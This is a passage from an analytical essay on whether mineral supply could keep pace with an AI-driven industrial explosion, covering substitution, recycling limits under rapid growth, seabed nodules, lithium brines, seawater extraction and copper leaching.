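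(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%. Mental work as a whole is a third of GDP, and making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth. Setting s to 99% in the formula gives the limits in the mineral table.

Past data give some support for a low elasticity. The share of US business income paid for the use of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. For the same reason, an input that becomes scarce should gain share. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared. The growth came from automating more tasks, and better machines for the tasks already automated would have added little. But they identified which tasks businesses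 had automated by asking ChatGPT, and the draft is preliminary.

In a cautious scenario based on American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improved as fast as those in the computer industry, growth would pass 6% by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040. Income would then explode before 2060 unless people still had to do some essential tasks.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because automation would come sooner than Jones assumes. *The economy is a graph not a pipeline* (2026) argues that the automated part of the economy could grow without waiting for the rest. A commenter there replied that this part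 would have to be as large as a big country's economy and include most industries, so it would have its own bottlenecks.

Very little of this debate is about materials. The weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model are tasks that only people can do, and the model contains no ore, land or fuel. Full automation removes those weak links by assumption, and growth in the model then explodes. Their forecasts are therefore an argument that full automation will come slowly or never be complete. They are not evidence about whether mines could keep up with it.

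The mathematics also applies to minerals, but minerals differ greatly from human labour in how fast their supply can grow. Human labour grows slowly however much the economy invests, and Jones and Tonetti assume that people get only 0.5% better at their tasks each year. Machines can build mines, so mineral supply can grow with the rest of the economy, though with a delay and at a higher cost per tonne. The closest equivalents of slow human labour in mining are the steps that more machines can't speed up, such as getting local consent.

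## Substitution and recycling

Manufacturers can respond to a shortage by using another material, redesigning the product to need less of the scarce one, or meeting the same need in a different way. Telephone companies did the last of these when they moved calls from copper cable to glass fibre. How quickly manufacturers can make such changes largely determines the elasticity of substitution, and therefore how much damage a mineral shortage would do. Recycling can also help, but how much depends on how fast demand is growing.

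### Using less

Wernick, Herman and colleagues (1997) report in *Materialization and Dematerialization* that aluminium cans' share of the US soft-drink market rose from 2% in 1964 to almost 90% in 1986. Makers also redesigned the can, making it 25% lighter between 1973 and 1992. In the average American car, about 100 kilograms of plastics, composites and high-strength steel replaced some 300 kilograms of ordinary steel.

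Each of these changes took around two decades. Across the US economy, materials use per dollar of GDP fell by about a third between 1970 and the early 1990s, or roughly 2% a year. Total tonnage showed no clear trend, so the savings were enough to offset ordinary growth. In an economy that doubles every year, using a third less of every material would delay a shortage by seven months.

Bigger savings are possible where designers have had little reason to use less material. Binder's solar film needs about one-fortieth as much copper per square metre as an ordinary solar plant, so the same amount of copper would allow the area of solar collectors to double more than five times.

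### The age of substitutability

In 1976 H. E. Goeller and Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued that industry could eventually rely almost entirely on materials too common to run out, with little loss in people's standard of living. It would build mainly with iron, aluminium, magnesium, glass, cement, wood and plastics. They made exceptions for fossil fuels, phosphorus and a few trace elements that crops need. Their worked example was mercury, which also featured in the title of a 1975 lecture on the thesis, *Age of substitutability: what do we do when the mercury runs out*. They found a substitute for each of its uses. Industry has since stopped using mercury for most of them, though mainly because it is poisonous.

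Goeller and Weinberg also invented "demandite", an imaginary material with the average composition of all the non-renewable resources a society uses. Wernick and colleagues recalculated it for the United States. In 1968 it was 83% hydrocarbons and 12% silicon dioxide, by number of molecules or atoms. Copper made up 0.04%, and half that by 1990. Apart from fuels, then, most of what industry uses is common. But copper's small share doesn't mean industry could do without it, just as mining's small share of spending doesn't mean mines are unimportant.

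The thesis depends on plentiful energy, because producers would have to get aluminium from clay and magnesium from seawater. The wartime magnesium boom is good evidence that they could. Phosphorus is a harder case because, as Ayres (2005) points out in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution*, every living thing needs it, so nothing can replace it in fertiliser. Ayres thinks there is probably enough ore for a couple of hundred years, but this estimate assumes ordinary rates of use.

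Ayres also doubts that anything could replace fossil carbon as a raw material for chemicals, and writes that no known chemical process makes hydrocarbons from carbon dioxide. This is wrong, because chemists have been able to make methane from carbon dioxide and hydrogen since around 1900. The process takes a lot of energy, but an economy with enough solar power could supply it, so carbon would not be a separate limit.

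Goeller and Weinberg had in mind a transition lasting many decades at least. An industrial explosion would need large parts of it to happen within a few years.

### Substitutes for 62 metals

The most thorough assessment of how replaceable metals are today is *On the materials basis of modern society* (2015), by Graedel, Harper and colleagues. For each of 62 metals, they listed the main uses, covering at least 80% of the tonnage. They used published research and interviews with materials scientists and product designers to find the best substitute in each use, and graded its performance as exemplary, good, adequate or poor.

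Half of all tungsten goes into very hard carbides for cutting tools and mining equipment, where boron nitride is an adequate replacement. Molybdenum or nickel alloys work well in place of tungsten in filaments, tool steels and turbine parts. The remaining 18% goes into uses too varied for any single substitute.

No metal had exemplary substitutes for all its major uses. For a dozen metals, the substitutes were inadequate or didn't seem to exist. Aluminium and zinc had fairly good substitutes, but copper, chromium, manganese and lead had no good ones for their major uses, and dysprosium and yttrium were among the hardest metals to replace.

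Even a good substitute may be scarce. The best replacement for a rare earth is usually another rare earth, which comes from the same mines. *Solutions of Critical Raw Materials Issues Regarding Iron-Based Alloys* describes a similar problem in tool steel, where niobium or titanium could replace tungsten and vanadium but are also on lists of critical raw materials.

These results are evidence against the view that buyers will switch metals as soon as the price rises. They are weaker evidence against Goeller and Weinberg, because the grades are for existing uses and are a poor guide to whether the same job could be done another way. Europium, for instance, was among the metals with the poorest substitutes, and was mainly used in the red phosphor of fluorescent lamps and older screens. LEDs, which need very little europium, then replaced most of those lamps without anyone having to find a better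 red phosphor. Europium's price fell by about 99% from its 2011 peak.

### Aluminium for copper

Substitutes for copper matter most, because copper is the large-tonnage metal most likely to run short. The main substitute in electrical equipment is aluminium, which has 61% of copper's conductivity and about 30% of its density. An aluminium cable with the same length and resistance as a copper one therefore needs 1/0.61 = 1.64 times the cross-section, which makes it 28% thicker, but it weighs about half as much.

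Aluminium wires have to be thicker than copper ones, but this hardly matters on an overhead line and their lower weight helps, so power companies have used aluminium there since the early twentieth century. Space is tight in a motor, and aluminium windings need 64% more room than copper ones, so the motor has to be bigger or waste more power. Transformers fall in between, and many already have aluminium windings.

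Household wiring shows how substitution can go wrong. Copper was expensive in the 1960s, and American builders put aluminium wiring into roughly two million homes between about 1965 and the early 1970s. The aluminium oxidised and slowly deformed under the screws that held it, so the joints loosened and overheated, and some started fires. Manufacturers brought out better alloys and connectors within about a decade, but many electricians still avoid aluminium for ordinary household circuits half a century later.

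Surveys for the International Copper Association have put the net loss to aluminium and other substitutes at around 1% of copper use a year. That is slow, given that copper costs roughly four times as much per tonne as aluminium. One reason is that copper makes up only 10 to 15% of the price of transformers and power cables, according to the IEA. If copper doubled in price, a transformer would cost perhaps an eighth more, and many buyers would pay that rather than approve a new design.

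Aluminium is plentiful enough for a much faster switch from copper. Replacing half of the world's annual copper use, about 14 million tonnes, would take 7 million tonnes of aluminium if all that copper were used for wiring. That is about a tenth of today's aluminium output, and smelting it would use about 0.3% of the world's electricity. Aluminium is also more than a thousand times as common in the crust as copper, a difference of about ten doublings.

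Fast growth would speed up the switch from copper to aluminium. In an economy that doubles every year, half of all equipment is less than a year old. Once engineers have a working aluminium design, it can be in half of all equipment a year later, without anyone replacing old wiring. Developing the design and correcting early mistakes would still take years.

### Batteries without cobalt

Lithium iron phosphate batteries are the biggest recent success in substitution. Most electric cars used to have battery cathodes that contained nickel and cobalt. John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas reported the iron-phosphate alternative in 1997, but the material conducted electricity badly. Researchers fixed this over the next several years with smaller particles and carbon coatings, and Chinese companies then used the cells in buses. The cells' share of the electric-car battery market was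 still well under a tenth in 2019 but had reached nearly half by 2024.

The substitution took 27 years from the laboratory, or about five years once manufacturers knew how to make the cells well. Five years is the better estimate of how long substitution would take in an emergency if the substitute already exists.

An iron-phosphate cell stores around 30% less energy per kilogram than a good nickel-based one and performs worse in the cold. Manufacturers made up some of the difference by fitting the cells directly into the battery pack, without the usual inner boxes. The cells are also cheaper and last longer, so buyers accepted them even without a cobalt shortage.

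Batteries made without cobalt still need lithium, and demand for lithium rose by nearly 30% in 2024, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2025*. Exploration has kept up so far, and the IEA reports that lithium reserves grew by about 75% between 2020 and 2025. Chinese companies have also begun to sell sodium-ion batteries, which contain no lithium but are even heavier than cobalt-free lithium batteries.

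The new cells also use phosphorus, the element that Goeller and Weinberg couldn't replace. They need about 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, so a terawatt-hour of them, roughly a year's output in the mid-2020s, takes a little over 1% of the phosphorus mined each year. After six more doublings of output, though, batteries would use nearly as much phosphorus as the world's farms do now.

### The cobalt shock and the magnets that followed

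In May 1978 rebels invaded Shaba, a province of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) that supplied a large share of the world's cobalt. Mining soon recovered, but buyers panicked. The main producers' price rose from under $7 a pound at the start of 1978 to $25 a year later.

Loudspeaker makers responded first. Many of their magnets were alnico, an alloy that contains cobalt, and within a few years most makers had switched to ferrite, a cheap ceramic made largely from iron oxide. Ferrite magnets had been on sale since the 1950s, so the makers had to change the shape of their speakers but didn't have to invent anything.

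Graedel and colleagues cite General Motors' work on magnets as a classic case of scarcity leading to a new material. In 1983 General Motors and the Japanese company Sumitomo Special Metals separately announced magnets made from neodymium, iron and boron, and General Motors was producing them in quantity by about 1987. Finding the material took five years and getting it into production took another four, even though the industry had a strong reason to hurry.

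The new magnets were stronger than the ones they replaced, which is unusual for a substitute. But they shifted the supply risk from Zaire's cobalt to rare earths, most of which China later refined. In 2025 some carmakers stopped work because they could not get these magnets, which the car industry had helped to invent in response to the earlier cobalt shortage.

Going back to ferrite would make magnets much larger and heavier, since it stores only about a tenth as much magnetic energy per unit of volume. The extra weight is acceptable in a loudspeaker or a pump, but it is a bigger problem in a robot arm. Each joint has to lift the motors further along the arm, so extra weight at the wrist means bigger motors at the elbow and shoulder too.

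Cars can also use motors with no permanent magnets. The motor in Tesla's first Model S, from 2012, makes its magnetic field with electric current, and BMW sells cars whose motors do this in a different way. Such motors are usually a few percentage points less efficient. A carmaker can therefore stop relying on rare-earth magnets, but normally only with the next generation of a model, several years later.

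Strong magnets without rare earths may eventually become available. Physicists reported unusually strong magnetism in an iron nitride in 1972, and about half a century later an American company, Niron Magnetics, set out to build a full-scale factory. It plans to make 1,500 tonnes a year, compared with more than 200,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets.

### What AI has found so far

In Scientific American's *Elemental Urgency*, Graedel suggests that scarcity should push engineers to design completely new materials. AI has made the first step, predicting candidate materials, very easy. Google DeepMind announced in 2023 that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of which it predicted to be stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

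"Stable" here means that the crystal is calculated not to break down into other known compounds at absolute zero. Such a crystal may still be impossible to make or have no practical use. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri looked through the list in 2024 and found very little that was new, believable and useful at once.

Fewer candidate materials have reached the laboratory. In 2023, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley reportedly made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists reviewed its X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 was clearly new, though the laboratory did work that fast. Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory screened 32 million possible battery materials and narrowed them to 18 in about 80 hours. They then made one, an electrolyte in which sodium replaces up to 70% of the lithium, and tested it in a small battery. A British start-up,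 Materials Nexus, used AI to design a magnet without rare earths in three months.

At the start of 2026, factories were not yet buying any of these by the tonne. Companies do sell alloys and coatings with recipes that software helped adjust, but those are variations on familiar materials. Such variations may offer most of the gain anyway. *Sustainable metals*, which grew out of a Royal Society meeting on cutting emissions, predicts that most scalable solutions will put existing materials to new uses.

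Getting from a good sample to a product takes longer than finding the sample. Someone has to make the material pure, then by the kilogram, then by the tonne, and it often behaves differently each time. It also has to suit the device and the factory. *A self-reliance framework for identifying strategic advanced materials* gives the example of platinum diselenide, which could replace indium oxide in a transistor with about the same performance, but only if it fits the design and the production method. (Platinum is hardly a common metal either.)

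New alloys must then be tested, which can take years. Hot steel parts slowly stretch under load, and engineers usually extrapolate measurements of this stretching to only about three times the length of the longest test. To rate a power-station steel for 100,000 hours, they need samples that have been under load for about 33,000 hours, or nearly four years. With full automation, robots could test thousands of alloys side by side, but each test would still take nearly four years. Testing at higher temperatures gives results sooner but may miss a kind of failure that only develops slowly.

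An economy that builds equipment to last a single year avoids most of this wait, because by the same rule a part with a one-year life needs a four-month test. Builders could also install a barely tested material in cheap equipment, though not in a jet engine, and replace whatever failed.

### How much scrap can supply

MacDonald (1978), in *Long-Term Availability of Natural Resources*, notes that metal can be recycled repeatedly, while coal releases its energy only once. Ayres adds that thermodynamics does not rule out recycling a scarce metal indefinitely, given enough energy.

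A 2011 review for the UN Environment Programme found that recyclers recovered more than half of the metal in discarded products for only 18 of 60 metals, and less than 1% for 34 of them. They recovered about half of the copper and less than 1% of the lithium, gallium and rare earths, though lithium recovery has improved since.

Metals that are easy to separate have the highest recycling rates. American recyclers were already meeting over 70% of the demand for lead in the 1990s, because most lead is in car batteries that drivers hand in whole. In 1986 they recovered only 7% of the cadmium in hazardous waste. Robots that could take any product apart for almost nothing would greatly increase the amount of metal recovered and also improve its quality. Most recycling today is downcycling, according to *Sustainable metals*, meaning that the recovered metal is less pure and goes into less demanding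 products. Steel from shredded cars, for example, contains copper from the wiring, which is very hard to remove once the two metals have melted together.

Growth limits recycling in a way that better robots can't fix. Suppose products last L years and demand for a metal grows at a continuous rate g. Today's scrap comes from the products of L years ago, when demand was smaller by a factor of exp(−gL). If recyclers recover a share r of the metal, scrap can cover

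r × exp(−gL)

of today's demand. The table gives the most it could cover, with perfect recovery.

| Growth in demand per year | Products last 1 year | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 74% | 41% |
| 30% (lithium in 2024) | 77% | 7% | 0.04% |
| 57% (Binder's economy on solar and batteries) | 64% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 100% | 50% | 0.1% | One part in a billion |

For copper, if products last about 30 years, demand grows 3% a year and 45% is recovered, the formula gives 18% as the share of copper that comes from old products. Common estimates are about 17%. Growth in demand also explains why recycling supplies so little of some metals, even with great effort. If lithium demand had always grown as fast as in 2024, even perfect recycling of ten-year-old batteries could have met only 7% of it. The IEA expects the average recycling rate for the main energy minerals to rise from about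 10% today to nearly 20% by 2040, but this assumes ordinary growth.

China's boom shows the effect at a less extreme speed. Graedel and colleagues report that in 2005 more than ten times as much nickel entered use in China as left it. Growth of 15% a year and a 15-year product lifetime would produce about that ratio. China had a fairly well-developed recycling system, but it mostly recycled factory waste, such as offcuts, rather than old products.

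The share of demand that scrap could cover would fall to one part in a billion only after 30 years of yearly doubling, and an economy growing that fast would run out of land for solar panels long before then. In the first years, scrap would still come from products made when the economy grew slowly. If it could cover 41% of demand at the start, it could cover about 21% after one year and 1.5% after five. A mix of product lifetimes would also raise the share. If a tenth of the metal went into products that lasted a year and the rest into products that lasted 30, scrap could cover 5% of demand even with yearly doubling.

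Short-lived equipment, such as Binder's one-year solar film, brings the recycled share back up to half, but a shorter life does not itself reduce the need for mined metal. Suppose the equipment in use contains 100 tonnes of copper this year and must contain 200 next year. If it lasts for decades, builders need 100 tonnes more. If it all wears out after a year, they need 200 tonnes, of which scrap supplies 100. Mines must supply 100 tonnes in both cases, plus any recycling losses in the second. Short-lived equipment saves ore only if it is lighter, as the film is, and recyclers recover nearly all of its metal every year.

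### Scrapping today's buildings and machines

The existing economy contains a lot of material. The United States alone has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but Binder finds that demolishing the surplus would save only a few months.

In Binder's test, a planner can demolish the capital of any industry and reuse its components elsewhere. Demolishing a shopping centre, for instance, frees the equivalent of some construction work and some machinery. A recovery fraction sets how much of the components' value survives. The gain of a few months assumes that all of it survives, which is far too generous.

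Most of the surplus is still in use or is housing, and houses contain very little that is useful for building a steelworks. Letting people put off buying new cars and appliances also makes almost no difference, because durable goods are less than 2% of consumption.

The test measures capital in dollars, so it could miss a shortage of a single metal. Copper is the most likely exception. A tenth of all the copper ever mined is 80 million tonnes. If copper use doubled every year, reclaiming that much would cover all of the extra demand in the first year and most of it in the second, about when new mines would be furthest behind demand. But much of the copper is in the walls of buildings, and someone would have to rewire them with aluminium first.

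## New sources of minerals on Earth

Recycling and demolition only recover metal that has already been produced, so a growing economy still needs new metal. If ordinary mines can't open fast enough, companies could turn to the deep seabed, brines and seawater, old mine waste or, as a last resort, ordinary rock. All of these hold huge amounts of some metals. The main differences between them are how much energy and equipment each tonne takes, whether anyone has extracted metal from them at scale, and how quickly output could grow.

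### Nodules on the seabed

Polymetallic nodules are potato-sized lumps of metal oxide that lie loose on the seabed, four to six kilometres down. The best-known field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, which covers 6 million square kilometres of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. The estimates below of the zone's metal content come from *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

| Metal | In the zone, million tonnes | Reserves on land, million tonnes | Years of present output in the zone |
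|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 5,950 | 1,700 | 300 |
| Nickel | 270 | 140 | 73 |
| Copper | 230 | 980 | 10 |
| Cobalt | 50 | 11 | 170 |

If nickel use doubled every year, land reserves would last 4.8 years, and all the nodules in the zone would add another year and a half. For copper, they would add less than four months.

To collect nodules, a vehicle drives across the mud, sucks them up and feeds them into a riser, a long pipe that carries them to a ship, so no drilling or blasting is needed. In October 2022 the Canadian firm The Metals Company and its partner Allseas tested this method at a depth of 4,280 metres. *Impacts of an industrial deep-sea mining trial on macrofaunal biodiversity* (Stewart, Wiklund and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prototype covered over 80 kilometres of seabed and raised more than 3,000 tonnes of nodules, the most of any trial so far.

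The company plans to raise 10.8 million tonnes a year from 2031, according to Mining Weekly's *NORI-D project, Pacific Ocean*. At that rate, it would raise the trial's 3,000 tonnes in about two and a half hours. The trial is good evidence that the machinery works, but nobody knows whether it can run for years.

Mining Technology puts the initial capital at about $4.9 billion. Each year the project would produce 97,000 tonnes of nickel, 70,000 of copper, 7,400 of cobalt and 2.4 million of manganese. Thirty-eight such projects, costing about $190 billion, would double the world's nickel supply and nearly double its cobalt. They would also produce over four times as much manganese as the world now mines.

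That surplus would reduce the profit from nodules. Edison Group's *The Metals Company*, an investor analysis, forecasts sales of $595 and operating costs of $340 per tonne of dry nodules. Its metal prices imply that about $185 of the sales comes from manganese. If a glut made the manganese worthless, the operating profit would fall from about $255 to $70 a tonne. The analysis also uses optimistic prices for nickel, copper and cobalt. At their market prices in August 2025, the profit would have been about $150 a tonne, even with the manganese sales.

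Energy is less of a problem. Raising a tonne of nodules takes tens of megajoules, while smelting it takes thousands. Dry nodules contain roughly as much nickel as Indonesian laterite ore, and the company plans to use the same kind of furnace, so producing a tonne of nickel from nodules should take about as much energy as producing it from laterite.

Once one project worked, output could probably grow faster than at deep mines on land, because shipyards can build ships and collectors in parallel and there is no shaft to sink. Even so, the company allows up to five years to reach full output.

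### Damage and permits at sea

Two months after the 2022 trial, Stewart's team found 37% fewer small animals in the collector's tracks than just before it, and 32% fewer species per sample. Numbers also vary a lot naturally, and had roughly halved in the same area in the two years before the trial. Outside the tracks, where stirred-up sediment had settled, the number of animals did not change, but a few species became more dominant.

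Damage from deep-sea nodule mining lasts for decades. Jones, Arias and colleagues returned to the site of a 1979 mining test after 44 years (*Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track*, 2025). Small animals in the sediment had largely recovered, though some of the samples came from beside the track. Large animals were still less than a third as common where the collector had passed as on undisturbed seabed. The tracks looked almost unchanged, because only a few millimetres of sediment settle there in a thousand years. An earlier comparison of 11 tests, *Biological responses to disturbance from simulated deep-sea polymetallic nodule mining*, found that very few groups of animals were back to normal after two decades. Animals that need a hard surface can't return where the nodules are gone, since nodules grow by millimetres in a million years.

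The 1979 test disturbed only about 0.4 square kilometres, so animals could move back in from all sides. At the nodule density that Jones and colleagues measured, The Metals Company's plan would clear nearly 600 square kilometres a year. The 38 projects needed to double nickel supply would clear an area slightly larger than Wales every year. Ships also pump waste water back into the sea, and *Review and Integrated Framework for Deep‐Sea Mineral Resources* warns that the resulting plumes can drift for tens of kilometres.

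This damage is one reason why 46 countries want a ban or a pause, according to IISD's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The International Seabed Authority, set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, regulates mining in international waters. For 25 years it has let companies explore, but it has not authorised any mining because its members are still negotiating the rules, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). IISD's calendar lists their next meetings in March and July 2027.

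The United States never joined the convention. Since April 2025 it has been reviving a 1980 law that lets it issue its own permits for international waters. The areas companies have claimed under this law in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone are already about half as large as those the Authority has designated for mining, and some of them overlap, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. The head of the Authority says that mining without its approval would violate international law.

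The Metals Company expects the US government to decide by mid-December on both its seabed exploration licence and its mining permit (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). Conservation groups have already sued over an earlier step, arguing that the government withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). In its own waters, the United States awarded its first seabed exploration leases in November. A company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*).

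Binder considers regulation, not technology, the binding constraint on nodule mining. That is mostly right, but the lack of rules has also held back the technology. IISD reports that many companies have spent far less on exploration than they planned and blame the missing rules.

### Lithium from brine

Lithium producers in Chile and Argentina pump brine from under salt flats into ponds and let the sun evaporate it for a year or more. They typically recover around half the lithium. In direct lithium extraction, the brine instead flows through beads that take up lithium and leave most of the sodium and magnesium behind. Fresh water washes the lithium out, and the plant concentrates it and turns it into lithium carbonate. The extraction step takes hours, and companies report recovering 80 to 90% of the lithium.

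A plant at Hombre Muerto in Argentina has combined direct lithium extraction with evaporation ponds since the late 1990s, and Chinese companies have built plants that use the method at salt lakes in Qinghai. In 2024 the French company Eramet opened a plant at Centenario in Argentina that needs no evaporation ponds to prepare the brine. It cost roughly $900 million and can in principle make 24,000 tonnes of lithium carbonate a year, which contains 4,500 tonnes of lithium. Eramet has taken longer than planned to reach that output. Every brine contains a different mixture of salts, so operators have to adjust each plant to its brine.

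About 53 plants of this size, costing some $50 billion in total, would double the world's lithium supply. Companies could build them in parallel on known brines, and could also use brines unsuitable for ponds, including those in oilfields. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that brines under southwestern Arkansas hold 5 to 19 million tonnes of lithium, enough for 20 to 80 years of present world use if companies could recover all of it. The main local obstacle is a shortage of fresh water, because many of the richest brines lie under deserts.

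### How much seawater it would take

The oceans contain about 230 billion tonnes of lithium and over 4 billion tonnes of uranium, but in very dilute form. If a plant recovers a share r of a metal with concentration c, then getting M tonnes a year takes a flow of

Q = M/(c × r)

The figures in the table are for a plant that recovers everything (r = 1). The last row shows the iodine needed for the version of Binder's solar film system that would match the world's present energy use.

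| Element | Milligrams per cubic metre | Tonnes needed | Water, cubic kilometres | Compared with a year's flow of the Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium, one year's world use | 170 | 240,000 | 1,400 | One-fifth |
| Uranium, one year's world use | 3.3 | 67,000 | 20,000 | 3 times |
| Iodine for 18 terawatts of film | 58 | 1.6 million | 28,000 | 4 times |

Desalination plants already pump seawater, but all of them together take in only about 15,000 tonnes of lithium a year.

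Pumping enough seawater to supply lithium for batteries would take a manageable amount of energy. A perfect pump would use 98 kilojoules to raise a cubic metre of seawater by 10 metres, which works out to 160 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of lithium. A battery needs about 0.1 kilograms of lithium per kilowatt-hour of capacity, so the pumping energy equals about 16 full charges. Separating the lithium from the water also takes energy. In 2021 researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia concentrated lithium from Red Sea water more than 40,000-fold in a laboratory cell. They estimated that the electricity would cost about $5 per kilogram of lithium, though the cell was tiny.

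Uranium is about 50 times more dilute in seawater than lithium, and pumping the water up 10 metres would use roughly a sixth of the electricity that an ordinary reactor can make from the uranium in it. Researchers therefore hang uranium-absorbing plastic fibres in the sea and let currents bring the water to them. In a Japanese trial around 2000, the fibres collected about a kilogram of uranium. Better fibres in later tests took up around 4 grams per kilogram of fibre in two months. If the fibres could be reused all year without wearing out, supplying today's reactors would take about 3 million tonnes of them, under 1% of the world's yearly plastic production. They do wear out, which is a large part of why most estimates put the cost of uranium from seawater at several times the market price.

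Seawater can't be a major source of copper, because all the oceans together hold only a few hundred million tonnes of dissolved copper, less than the reserves on land. Magnesium is the metal that industry has extracted from seawater on a large scale, and it is over 7,000 times as concentrated there as lithium.

### Leaching waste and low-grade ore

In heap leaching, a mining company piles crushed copper ore on a plastic liner and trickles dilute acid through the pile to dissolve the copper. The ore needs no fine grinding or smelting.

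Acid alone dissolves copper oxides but not sulphides, which hold most of the world's copper. Those need an oxidant as well, usually dissolved iron. For chalcopyrite, the commonest copper mineral, the reaction is

CuFeS₂ + 4Fe³⁺ → Cu²⁺ + 5Fe²⁺ + 2S

As Fe³⁺ oxidises the mineral, it turns into Fe²⁺ and is soon used up. In bioleaching, bacteria use oxygen from the air to turn the Fe²⁺ back into Fe³⁺. This works well for some sulphides, but a thin film forms on chalcopyrite and nearly stops the reaction.

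| Ore in the heap | Typical copper recovery | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Oxides | 70–85% | 2–6 months |
| Easily leached sulphides | 75–85% | 9–18 months |
| Chalcopyrite, older methods | 10–25% | Years |

Rio Tinto says its Nuton process, which uses selected bacteria and controls the heap's temperature and chemistry, can recover up to 85% of the copper from these hard-to-leach ores. The process produced its first copper at the Johnson Camp mine in Arizona in December 2025, and the company aims to produce about 30,000 tonnes there over four years. The mine will be a much better test than laboratory columns, because air and heat spread unevenly through a real heap.

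Freeport-McMoRan has gone further by recovering copper from material it had already dug up. It added heat and chemicals to old heaps and covered them to keep them warm, and its extra output rose from very little in 2021 to about 97,000 tonnes in 2024. Much of the equipment it needed was already in place. The company estimates that its stockpiles contain about 18 million tonnes of copper it had written off, and it hopes to recover 360,000 tonnes a year by around 2030, more than Mingomba's planned output.

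Mills also leave copper in their waste. If they have lost 15% of it on average, the waste from the 800 million tonnes mined so far holds about 140 million tonnes, or six years of output. Minera Valle Central in Chile has reprocessed waste from the El Teniente mine since the 1990s and makes nearly 30,000 tonnes of copper a year. Mill waste is already ground, but a lot of it is scattered, low in copper or buried under newer waste.

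Slow leaching matters more when the economy is growing fast. Suppose a heap releases its copper evenly over L years while the ore that companies stack grows at a continuous rate g. Compared with instant leaching, they have to stack

gL/(1 − exp(−gL))

times as much ore to get the same copper now. With yearly doubling, that is 1.4 times for a one-year heap and 2.4 times for a three-year heap. The extra ore still yields its copper later, so this is a bearable cost. Acid could be a tighter limit, as it was in 2026.

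Companies can mine some deposits without digging, by drilling wells, pumping acid or another solution through the rock and bringing it back up with the metal dissolved in it. More than half of the world's uranium comes from such wells, and output in Kazakhstan, the largest producer, grew by 30% a year between 2004 and 2009. For copper, the Canadian company Taseko built a plant at Florence in Arizona for under $300 million. It can make about 38,000 tonnes a year, at a capital cost of roughly $7,000 per tonne of yearly capacity, well below that of a typical new mine. However, the method only works where liquid can flow through the rock, and regulators need to be confident that the acid won't reach drinking water. Geologists had known about the Florence deposit since around 1970, but Taseko got its final federal permit only in 2023.

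### Metals from ordinary rock

If every better source ran out, producers could break down common rock chemically. Skinner's estimates for rock beyond the mineralogical barrier imply that this would take about 5.6 megajoules per kilogram, or $78 of energy per tonne at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The table assigns the whole cost to one metal at a time. It leaves out equipment and chemicals, so real costs would be higher.

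| Metal | Grams per tonne of average crust | Energy cost per kilogram of metal | Share or multiple of its recent price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 82,000 | $1 | About 30% |
| Neodymium | 41 | $1,900 | 17 times |
| Nickel | 84 | $930 | 60 times |
| Copper | 60 | $1,300 | 90 times |

Industry could afford to extract aluminium, silicon and magnesium from ordinary rock, and the cost of doing so limits how high their prices can go. The same is true of iron, though its ores are so plentiful that industry would hardly need to turn to ordinary rock. These are also the elements that Goeller and Weinberg wanted to build with.

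Whether buyers could afford scarce metals extracted from ordinary rock depends on how much of the metal a product needs. An electric car's motor contains around half a kilogram of neodymium, which would cost a little under $1,000 at the price in the table. Most buyers could afford that. The same car contains about 80 kilograms of copper, which would cost over $100,000. Even if energy became ten times cheaper, copper from ordinary rock would cost about nine times today's price. Carmakers would switch to aluminium long before copper became that expensive, so for most uses, the option of switching to aluminium would cap copper's price well below the cost of extracting it from ordinary rock.

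Extracting several metals from the same rock could spread the cost of processing it. Matching today's world aluminium output from average crust would mean dissolving roughly 900 million tonnes of rock a year. With perfect recovery, that rock would also yield more gallium than the world now produces and, by common estimates, more dysprosium, but only 0.2% as much copper.

### Which sources could come first

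The timings below are rough guesses for an economy that has automated labour and gives these projects high priority. Each is the time from the decision to go ahead until output is large enough to notice in the world market, assuming the legal obstacles remain.

| Source | Main metals | Years | Technical obstacle | Legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old heaps and mine waste | Copper | 1–2 | Slow leaching, acid supply | Few at working mines |
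| Direct extraction from brine | Lithium | 2–3 | Adjusting each plant to its brine | Water rights |
| Leaching in place | Uranium, copper | 3–5 | Few suitable deposits | Groundwater protection |
| Seabed nodules | Nickel, cobalt, manganese | 4–7 | Years of continuous running at depth | No international rules, disputed US permits |
| Seawater | Lithium, uranium, iodine | 5–10 | Cheap, durable absorbents | Few |
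| Ordinary rock | Aluminium | 5–10 | New plants, high energy use | Ordinary mining permits |

Removing the legal obstacles would speed up seabed nodule mining and in-place leaching the most. Leaching wells at known copper deposits could then start producing within about two years. The first nodule fleets could start within about three, the time it takes to build the ships. Extraction from seawater would hardly speed up.

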